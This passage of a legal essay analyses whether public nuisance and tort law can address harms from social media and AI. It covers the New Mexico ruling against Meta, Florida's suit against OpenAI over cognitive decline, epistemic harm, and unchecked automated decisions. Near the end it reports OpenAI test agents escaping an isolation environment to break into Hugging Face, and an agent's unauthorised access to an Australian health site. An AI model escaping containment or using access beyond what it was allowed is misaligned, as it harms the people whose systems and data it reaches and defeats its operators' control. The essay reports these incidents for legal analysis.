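Judge Biedscheid gave a second reason that does not depend on public services. New Mexico's statute defines a public nuisance as something that interferes with public rights *or* is injurious to "public health, safety, morals or welfare". In *State ex rel. Marron v. Compere* (1940), the state's Supreme Court allowed an action to stop an unqualified man from practising medicine, because treating the public without the necessary skill put a whole community's health at risk. Each of his patients would have suffered a private injury, and none of the harm involved land or a public place. The judge reasoned that Meta's design choices similarly endangered young people across the state.

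*Compere* is useful authority for the state, but it concerned a man who was breaking the law every time he saw a patient, and the remedy was to stop him. Using the same idea to make a lawful business redesign its service and pay for a health programme is a larger step. Meta's conduct was also partly unlawful, because the jury had found that it misled young people, and the judge treated that verdict as evidence that the interference was unreasonable. He did not decide whether the verdict alone would have been enough, because he thought the state had also proved unreasonableness in other ways.

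### Causation among many causes

New Mexico's teenagers used apps from several companies, and Meta's were not the most popular. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate images of the victim.

Judge Biedscheid used New Mexico's standard jury instruction as a guide. Under it, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, but must be reasonably connected to it as "a significant link". He also followed *ConAgra*, in which paint companies argued that each should be liable only in proportion to its contribution, and the California court answered that a company is liable if it was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance, whatever others did. To support the finding against Meta, he cited school officials who testified that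 Instagram gave them more trouble than any other app. This testimony was thinner evidence than the usage figures because it came from a few witnesses, but it described harm, which the figures did not measure.

Meta also pointed to poverty, violence and family problems, from which young New Mexicans suffer more than most. The judge replied with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which a defendant must pay for the full consequences of injuring someone who was unusually fragile. Under this rule, the population's vulnerability does not excuse Meta, but the rule does not establish that Meta injured that population. The finding that it did rests on Ward's estimates and on the other experts who considered social media a substantial contributor.

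### From $3.7 billion to $567 million

At the start of the second phase, the state asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Meta had already objected that New Mexico's nuisance law did not permit such an award and that the plan bore no reasonable relationship to its conduct (MLex, 2026, *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*). After the trial, the state lowered its request to $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*), and the judge started from the estimate in the state's post-trial filing.

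He reduced the sum in three ways. The state's plan ran for 15 years, but he allowed only five because he thought the full term would involve treating harms that did not yet exist. He lowered the total again because other social media companies shared responsibility, although Meta had not tried to show how the harm should be divided. He also excluded the cost of whole new clinics or hospitals. The final sum is about 60% of the $953 million. He referred to Meta's "market share" but did not give a percentage or show his arithmetic, which may make the figure hard for an appeal court to check.

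| Purpose of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Running and evaluating the programme | $9 million |
| Total | $567 million |

On causation, the judge followed *ConAgra* in holding that a company cannot escape liability for a nuisance because others contributed to it, but he then reduced the amount owed because other companies were also responsible. The two rulings are in tension but compatible, since judges have wide discretion over remedies of this kind. The result is close to the English approach in *Barker*, where each employer paid for its own share of the risk. New Mexico will have to get the rest of the money from the other companies or from taxpayers.

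The judge acknowledged that no New Mexico court had ordered an abatement fund before. He relied on *ConAgra*, the Huntington case and a court's general power to adapt its orders to the circumstances. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* likened the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up. The comparison suits the lead-paint fund, which paid to remove a hazard from houses, but nearly three-quarters of the New Mexico money will pay to treat people. Treating someone who is already ill looks much like compensating her, except that the state receives the money and she does not have to prove anything. Meta made it harder to object that the fund is compensation when it conceded, in its own factory comparison, that a polluter can be required to cure existing harm.

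### What the judge would not order

The state wanted the court to change how the platforms work, but it failed on the most important features. Judge Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations together encourage problematic use by teenagers, but he did not restrict them. Doing so might violate the First Amendment or Section 230 because these features determine how users see other people's posts. He also feared that restricting only Meta, whose competitors were not in court, would damage the company and send teenagers to other apps.

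He turned down stricter age checks for similar reasons, and because a federal children's privacy law limits the data companies can collect from anyone under 13. He declined to ban end-to-end encryption on Facebook. He excluded WhatsApp from the order because the app does not recommend people or content, and he rejected an independent monitor because the state's proposal was too vague about what the monitor would measure.

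Under the remaining requirements, Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts by default, and stop recommending their accounts to adults they are not connected with. It must also show regular notices about the platforms' risks and the tools for avoiding them, and prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors. Meta had presented the misuse of its chatbots as a surprise, but the judge replied that companies should expect teenagers to use them in ways that cause harm.

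The factory comparison fits this part of the order badly. Abatement is supposed to stop the pollution, but the judge left in place the design features he had found most compelling to teenagers and relied mainly on warnings to address them. He acknowledged that regulating industry-wide features required legislation. After the ruling, the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) recommended that the legislature write age verification into state law.

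### The appeal and the national settlement

Meta said it would appeal, as it had after the jury's verdict in March, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. If the company posts a bond, the five-year period will not run while any appeal is pending. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* noted that the safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. (A $25 billion judgment for New Mexico against the company in October 2026, reported in ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), came from a separate case about privacy and content moderation.)

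On 26 August, less than three weeks after the nuisance ruling, Meta (2026) announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The settlement still needed court approval then. New Mexico did not take part. Texas reached its own agreement with Meta, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

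| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | No notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, with exceptions | Apps mostly blocked from midnight to 6 am by default |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers can turn it off |
| Algorithmic feed | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed without it |
| Duration | Five years | Mostly ten years |
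| Money | $567 million, plus the $375 million penalty | About $18 billion, nearly a third of it conditional |

The conditional part of the settlement addresses the problem that troubled Judge Biedscheid. The states will receive about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums. Meta agreed to this partly because it wants its rivals to face the same restrictions, but no court could have imposed such terms on companies that were not before it. The settlement also leaves the law unchanged, because nobody had to decide whether teenagers' mental health is a public right.

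### The school districts

School districts are public bodies, but in these cases they also claim for their own expenses, such as counsellors they would not otherwise have hired. Those expenses are purely economic losses, which in most states are difficult to recover through an ordinary negligence claim. Public nuisance may avoid this problem, because a district can argue that the cost of running a disrupted school is a special injury that the rest of the public does not share.

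Courts have disagreed about the districts' claims. A California state appeal court refused to revive four districts' suits, but in October 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge handling the national litigation, let districts and local governments proceed with claims against the platforms. Meta appealed, arguing that Section 230 gave it immunity from suit, according to MediaPost's *Meta Wants Appeals Court To Throw Out Addiction Suits*.

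Breathitt County, a small rural district in eastern Kentucky, was the first district in line for a federal trial. The companies asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. She refused, deciding only that a reasonable jury could find for the district. The parties then settled for $27 million, so no jury considered the evidence.

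Breathitt was one of six school districts selected as test cases, along with districts in Arizona, Georgia, Maryland, New Jersey and South Carolina. A verdict in any of them would show how a jury judges the claim that social media has damaged a school. It would be more informative than the New Mexico ruling in one respect, because a district can produce budgets and staffing records for a few thousand pupils, while a state has to rely mainly on surveys. But those records may show only that the district spent more on mental health, and the district would still have to persuade jurors that the platforms were a substantial reason for the increase.

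### How much depends on one judge and one statute

A trial judge's ruling does not bind any other court, even in New Mexico. On appeal, Judge Biedscheid's findings of fact will be hard to overturn, because appeal courts generally defer to the judge who heard the witnesses. But they will decide for themselves whether those facts amount to a public nuisance and whether the law allows an abatement fund. When he gave judgment, no appeal court had ruled on either question in a New Mexico social media case.

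The wording of New Mexico's statute probably helps the state less than it seems to. Oklahoma's statute also covers conduct that endangers the health or safety of a considerable number of people, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court still confined public nuisance to shared resources in the opioid case. A New Mexico appeal court could do the same. Meta can argue that even the decisions the judge relied on to define a public right mostly involved bridges, water, smoke and smells.

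Two of the reasons courts gave for rejecting the earlier product cases apply much less to Meta. The paint and drug companies no longer controlled their products when people were hurt, and by then they were doing little that a court could order them to stop. Meta still runs Instagram and can change it quickly. The same is true of a company that operates a chatbot, though not of one that has released a model for others to download and run. A judge elsewhere could therefore accept the Rhode Island and Oklahoma decisions on paint and pills and still distinguish a case about an online service on those two points.

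The earlier cases are harder to distinguish on the public right. If appeal courts require interference with a shared resource, a state suing an AI company will need evidence like the full psychiatric wards in New Mexico. If they accept the judge's second reason, that widespread danger to health is enough, nearly any product that makes large numbers of people ill could be a public nuisance, limited mainly by the requirements of unreasonable conduct and substantial contribution. Those requirements would restrict liability, but they are close to the ones in negligence, and a state could meet them without showing that any particular person was injured. Courts that worry about that result are likely to prefer Ohio's answer and leave the matter to product liability or the legislature.

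## Could damage to people's reasoning and shared knowledge be compensated?

In June 2026, two months before the New Mexico ruling, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames ChatGPT for suicides and shootings, which the law already treats as injuries, and for "cognitive decline", which generally counts as an injury only if someone is ill or has a damaged brain.

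Epistemic degradation is a decline in people's ability to reason and know things, or in a community's shared means of telling true from false. It takes three forms, which tort law would treat very differently. A student who lets a chatbot do her homework may become worse at algebra. A man may lose his savings because he believed a chatbot's false answer. The residents of a town may no longer have a source they all accept for checking rumours.

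### A person who reasons less well

American courts have heard claims similar to the student's in lawsuits against schools. Peter W. left a San Francisco high school at 18 with the reading ability of a ten-year-old. He alleged that his teachers had carelessly missed his reading problems, given him books he could not read and moved him up a grade every year regardless. He sought compensation for lost earnings and the cost of tutoring. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a California appeals court held that the district owed him no duty of care.

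The court thought a judge would have no standard for calling a lesson careless, because educators disagree about how to teach. Learning to read also depends on health, home life and many other things a school does not control. The court doubted that Peter W. had suffered an injury in the legal sense, and it expected claims from disappointed students "in countless numbers", which schools would have to spend public money defending.

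New York's highest court was more sympathetic in *Donohue v. Copiague Union Free School District* (1979). Edward Donohue had a high school diploma but could not read well enough to fill in job applications. The judges thought his complaint could fit an ordinary negligence claim, and that nobody could in good faith deny that such a graduate had been injured. They still rejected the claim because state law puts education officials in charge of the schools, and the court did not want to supervise them. Most American courts have since rejected similar claims, which lawyers call "educational malpractice".

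English law is less strict. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords held that a school psychologist who failed to spot a girl's dyslexia owed her a duty of care, and that failing to relieve the effects of dyslexia could count as a personal injury. Lord Nicholls limited the ruling to "specific, identifiable mistakes" and excluded claims that a school's teaching was generally poor.

The New York court's reason does not apply to a chatbot company such as OpenAI, which is not in charge of public education. The concern about public money does not apply either, but it never fully explained why courts reject educational malpractice claims. In *Ross v. Creighton University* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected one against a private university.

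The lack of a standard is also less of a problem with a product, because a court can compare one design with another. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students were randomly assigned to practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without it, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints largely removed that penalty. A student's lawyer would have little trouble naming an alternative design, because OpenAI has itself offered a "study mode" that asks guiding questions since July 2025, although students can switch it off.

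The company's best argument is that anyone who copies homework knows she will learn less, and the law does not usually require warnings about obvious risks. But the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, which makes the risk harder to call obvious. A company that sells a general-purpose tool can also argue that, unlike a school, it never undertook to teach anyone. That argument is weaker if the company advertises the tool to students.

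Causation would still be hard to prove. Even if a year of using the chatbot for homework raised the exam failure rate from 30% to 40%, the risk would not have doubled, so no student could win on those figures alone. A student with good marks from the year before and a log showing she had pasted in every exercise would have a better case than Peter W., who could not show what he would have learned from better teaching.

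A court could value damage to a person's reasoning by the cost of repairing it, such as six months of tutoring, as courts that allow medical monitoring claims do with the cost of tests. But the tutoring may cost much less than a lawsuit, and a class action would be hard to organise. If someone's only complaint is that they think less clearly than they used to, there is no bill to measure the loss by, and a judge would probably reject the claim, as the California court rejected Peter W.'s.

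### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's case avoids some of these problems because the claimant is a state. Four of the complaint's ten counts rely on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the others include negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The complaint lists cognitive decline among the harms Floridians have suffered, along with monetary loss, mental illness and physical harm.

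In its ordinary negligence count, the state mentions only mental and emotional harm, violence and death, not cognitive decline. It includes cognitive decline in the gross negligence count, as one of the dangers that it says gave OpenAI a heightened duty of care. Under design defect, the state argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to cause cognitive decline or behavioural addiction in teenagers. Under failure to warn, it alleges that OpenAI never told users that the chatbot could do this. In the nuisance count, it lists cognitive decline among the harms that OpenAI should have known its design would cause statewide.

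The complaint also describes the harm from relying on ChatGPT as "physiological". That word could matter a great deal, since tort law protects the body more readily than anything else. But under the English asbestos cases, a bodily change is not an injury if people can still do everything they did before, and many American courts would agree. The state would therefore have to show that users had lost an ability, which is the same problem the student faces.

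Florida makes a more unusual argument under the risk–benefit test, by which a design can be defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The state counts human extinction among ChatGPT's dangers because OpenAI and Altman have themselves warned of it. It then lists dangers it calls more immediate, including self-harm, violence and cognitive decline.

The risk of extinction is unlikely to help the state win damages. A defendant is normally liable only for harm that comes from the danger that made its conduct wrongful. If a kettle is defective because it might explode, a customer who trips over its cable cannot rely on that defect. No one in Florida has yet suffered a loss from the risk of extinction. The complaint quotes a 2015 blog post by Altman about superhuman machine intelligence, but a defect claim is about the product as released. The extinction argument would also make every advanced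 chatbot defective, however carefully its maker treated teenagers. It would better support a request for a court order, because a court can issue one before harm occurs, but the state would then have to show that the danger was imminent.

OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product, and argues this in three separate suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts agree, Florida will lose its two strict liability counts. The trade practices counts would survive, and they may be the state's strongest. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment, and each wilful violation can cost up to $10,000. Florida could therefore win a large sum for misleading statements about safety without proving that anyone's mind had declined.

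So far, the case has mostly been a dispute over which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because the complaint refers to a federal statute on children's privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September the federal judge sent the case back to state court because she lacked jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

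In the latest reported step, on 28 September, Florida asked a Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The grounds listed in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) are mostly security incidents, such as an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site, and the protection of children. They do not include cognitive decline. OpenAI replied that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

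### The evidence for cognitive decline

If the product liability counts reach trial, Florida will need to prove that chatbots can cause cognitive decline. The complaint relies most heavily on an MIT experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), and a Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft survey by Lee and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). For its allegations about loneliness and dependence, it cites an MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

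| Study | Participants | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 adults from Boston-area universities, 18 of whom returned for a final session | Essays written with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided | Brain signals during writing, recall and essay quality |
| Lee and colleagues | 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly | Describing 936 examples of their own use | Their own reports of effort and confidence |
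| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Four weeks of daily chatbot use in assigned styles | Questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use |

The complaint reports that brain activity "was almost halved" in the essay experiment. Kosmyna's team measured connectivity, which is how strongly signals in different parts of the brain influence one another, and found it up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group than in people writing unaided. They measured it while ChatGPT was doing part of the task, so the difference may only reflect that the group had less work to do. The complaint is right that 83% of the ChatGPT group (15 of 18) could not quote from an essay they had just written, but most of them could in the next two sessions, when they knew the question was coming.

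Only the final session tests what happens after people stop using ChatGPT. Nine participants who had written three essays with it wrote one unaided, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided throughout. But the comparison group had already practised in three sessions, so the difference may reflect training the nine had missed, and nine people are too few to settle it. On the project's website, the researchers ask journalists not to say that AI makes people "dumber".

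In a survey by Lee and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own skills reported more. The state alleges in its complaint that the survey found excessive AI use "leads to weakened judgment and critical thinking skills". The survey could not have shown this, because it tested nobody's judgement and questioned each person only once. The passage the state quotes about diminished skill describes it only as an effect that AI "can potentially" have.

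The four-week trial was much larger, and the complaint accurately reports that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's style and the topics of conversation, not the amount of use, and every participant had a chatbot. Lonely people may simply have talked to it for longer. The trial also did not measure reasoning.

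Stronger evidence comes from studies that test people after taking the AI away, as the Turkish experiment did. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool and let half of them use an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they report that the assisted half scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who had asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had let it write the code.

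These experiments concern skills that people failed to gain, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined a skill that people already had. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed, but it comes closest to measuring a real decline.

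Altogether, the evidence supports the limited claim that people who hand over a task to AI can become worse at it or fail to become good at it. It does not yet support Florida's broader claim that users have lost the ability to think critically. The difference also matters to the failure-to-warn count, because Florida law requires a manufacturer to warn of risks that were known or knowable from the prevailing scientific knowledge of the time. Almost all of this research also dates from 2025 or later.

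The Polish study also shows how a loss of reasoning can become compensable without any change in the law. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths has no obvious claim, since she keeps her job and her salary. But if she misses a patient's growth, the patient may have a claim against her or the hospital for the resulting cancer or the lost chance of avoiding it.

### A person misled to their loss

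Tort law has long compensated people who, like the man who lost his savings, lose money by believing something false. But he would have trouble finding a defendant who committed the wrong. Deceit requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and nobody at the company knew what the chatbot would tell him. A claim for a careless statement would probably fail too, because the maker of a general-purpose chatbot does not usually take on responsibility for advising its users.

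Florida's misrepresentation count avoids this by relying on OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT instead of ChatGPT's output. The company advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and the state alleges that consumers believed it. People wrote that sentence, so a court can ask what they knew. The man could try the same approach with Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", but OpenAI would call it sales talk that no reasonable person takes literally.

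People physically injured by false information cannot always recover compensation. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph seems closer to a chart, while one that discusses mushrooms in general is closer to a book.

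The leading American decision on false statements by a chatbot is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights organisation. The summary wrongly listed, among the suit's allegations, that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the organisation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the statement was false, and never published it.

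Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT's replies had included a warning that it could not open his link, and OpenAI's terms included a warning that its output could be wrong. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and as a public figure he had to show more than carelessness anyway. The court would not infer fault merely because ChatGPT had made something up. Third, Walters had suffered no loss.

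Walters had a weak case because the only person who read the false statement did not believe it. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has better facts. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI summary in Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If the company proves that, it will have shown both that readers were deceived and that it suffered a loss that a court can calculate.

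Judge Cason's reliance on warnings helps AI companies, perhaps too much. A general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes costs them nothing and makes them harder to sue, whether or not it leads anyone to check an answer. If users keep trusting the chatbot despite the notice, the law's test of what a reasonable reader believes will increasingly differ from what readers actually believe.

Even a generous court applying defamation or deceit would not compensate a person merely for holding a false belief. Defamation compensates the person the false statement is about, and deceit compensates someone who acted on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Riehl would have had no claim even if he had believed the story about Walters for the rest of his life.

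### A community that cannot tell true from false

The residents of the imaginary town have a different complaint, which remains even if none of them can show an individual loss. Research on persuasion is the obvious place to look for evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

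*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a situation closer to what people fear from a dishonest chatbot. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against participants' positions on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. After eight weeks, their opinions had shifted by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

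The result is hard to build a tort on. A judge would most readily call covert steering wrongful, but it hardly worked. Open argument worked very well, but with a willing listener it is ordinary politics. A one-point shift among millions of users might still matter in a close vote, though a changed opinion on one policy may not change a person's vote, and no voter could prove that she was among those whose opinions shifted.

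People can also be persuaded without becoming worse at telling true from false. An earlier study by Hackenburg and other researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), is more relevant. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that tuned its chatbot to win arguments might therefore spread more falsehoods without intending to. But chatbots can also repair shared knowledge. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking to a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% among people who held it, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

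The town's most plausible claim would be in public nuisance, so it would need a public right to reliable knowledge. Florida does not claim such a right. Its complaint says that chatbots make errors on around 45% of questions about world events, but its nuisance count relies on rights to public health, safety and peace. The 45% figure also covers more than factual errors. It comes from a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, and 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems.

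The best argument for a public right is based on institutions rather than beliefs. A community settles many facts through bodies that everyone depends on and nobody can divide up, such as courts, election offices, land registries and emergency services. The Florida complaint includes an example but doesn't emphasize it. Mark Klingensmith, a Florida appeal judge, has said that his court keeps receiving more filings that misuse AI, and lawyers in several states have paid fines for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. A woman with a custody case needs the court to find the right precedents and hear her case on time, even if she has never used a chatbot. If invented cases took up enough of the judges' time, she would lose access to something open to everyone, like the boy in New Mexico who cannot get a psychiatric bed.

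This argument has a little historical support. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone listed eavesdroppers and "common scolds" among public nuisances, so the category has not always been limited to things like roads, rivers and smells. But common scolds are an embarrassing precedent, and modern American courts have been moving towards a focus on shared physical resources.

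The first objection to compensation is that a million people who each believe something false have separate private problems, as the Restatement's landowners do. A judge can compare a polluted stream with a clean one, but there is no agreed level of public knowledge to restore. To find that a chatbot had damaged public knowledge, the judge might also have to decide what is true about vaccines, elections or a war, which raises free-speech problems as well as practical ones.

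Some shared knowledge also disappears without anyone doing wrong. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public, with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. People were presumably asking the chatbot instead, and its answers do not go into an archive that everyone can read. The community loses something, but tort law does not hold the chatbot's maker liable for that loss, just as it does not hold a baker liable for drawing customers away from a rival.

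A right tied to particular institutions could survive most of these objections. A court can count fake citations and measure the delay they cause without deciding any contested question. Causation would still be hard to prove, because a lawyer who files an invented case without reading it is the more obvious wrongdoer. But under the nuisance cases, a company is liable if it was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and a developer that knows its system invents cases can foresee that some lawyers will file them. A remedy would also be practical, because a judge could order the developer to make the system check each citation against a public database before displaying it, whereas no comparable order would restore the town's trust in a common source of news.

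EU law deals with the wider harm, but mostly outside the courts. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to "civic discourse" and elections. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act also lets users seek compensation for breaches, but only for damage or loss they have suffered themselves.

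## Could loss of human oversight of AI be compensated?

People have oversight of an AI system if they can review what it does, correct it and stop it. They can lose that oversight in three ways, and courts would treat each very differently. A computer may make a decision about someone without any person checking it. A system may escape its operator's control and do damage. Or a society may come to depend on systems that nobody can correct, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

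### Decisions that nobody checked

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. For almost two years, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. It sent people questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used, and counted a missing reply against them. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later re-examined about 22,000 of the automated findings and found that 93% were wrong.

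Grant Bauserman, who had lost his tax refund this way, sued the agency. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state if it violated their right to due process under the state constitution. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million.

The lack of human review helped make the state's conduct unlawful, but the damages were for the money the state took. The same court had drawn that distinction in 2019, when it decided whether the claimants had met a six-month deadline for notifying the state. It held that the deadline ran from the day the agency seized a claimant's property, not the day it accused him of fraud, because he had not suffered the loss he was suing over until the seizure.

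The U.S. Supreme Court had already considered damages for a missing hearing in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), where Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without giving them a proper chance to defend themselves. The Court held that if the schools would have suspended them anyway, each pupil could recover no more than one dollar unless he proved that the lack of a hearing had itself caused him distress or other injury. A real fraudster whom MiDAS caught without human review would therefore have a valid constitutional claim but recover almost nothing.

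Australia's Robodebt scheme led to much larger payments. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' declared earnings with tax records that gave only an annual total, which a computer spread evenly over the year. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had truthfully declared nothing. The government then expected her to prove that she had not been overpaid. Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand.

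In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement in which the government paid A$112 million, roughly as interest on the money it had wrongly held. It was already refunding about A$751 million and cancelling the remaining debts. The class had also sued in negligence, which might have compensated them for distress, but it was doubtful that the government owed benefit recipients a duty of care.

A royal commission then reported in 2023 on what ministers and officials had known about the scheme's legal flaws. The claimants' lawyers went back to court, claiming misfeasance in public office, a tort that covers officials who cause harm by knowingly or recklessly exceeding their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Both settlements concerned the same computer method, but by the second there was new evidence about the people in charge of it.

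EU law comes closest to protecting human review itself. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that people can get compensation for a breach of the regulation only if they show that it caused them some damage, even if the damage was slight.

Private companies in the United States have no constitutional duty to give their customers a hearing, so a claimant must rely on a contract or a statute. Families of elderly patients allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to cut off nursing care, although its policies promised that clinical staff would make such decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let their contract claims continue. A contract can therefore give a customer a right to human review, but the families would still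 measure most of their loss by the care the patients did not receive.

### A system that escapes its operator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Courts already know how to handle most losses from a break-in, such as the cost of investigating it and repairing the systems. The dispute is over whether the company has to pay only if it was careless.

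In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a worm that escapes from a company's test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the company could be liable in negligence for failing to take reasonable precautions. A victim would have to identify a precaution the company should have taken, which may be difficult if only the company knows how it ran the test.

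Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI under the state's hacking law in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The rule does not make OpenAI strictly liable, because the company can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The non-profit did not own the hacked computers, so it will probably have to show a loss of its own.

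Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. American courts now apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts consider how valuable the activity is to society.

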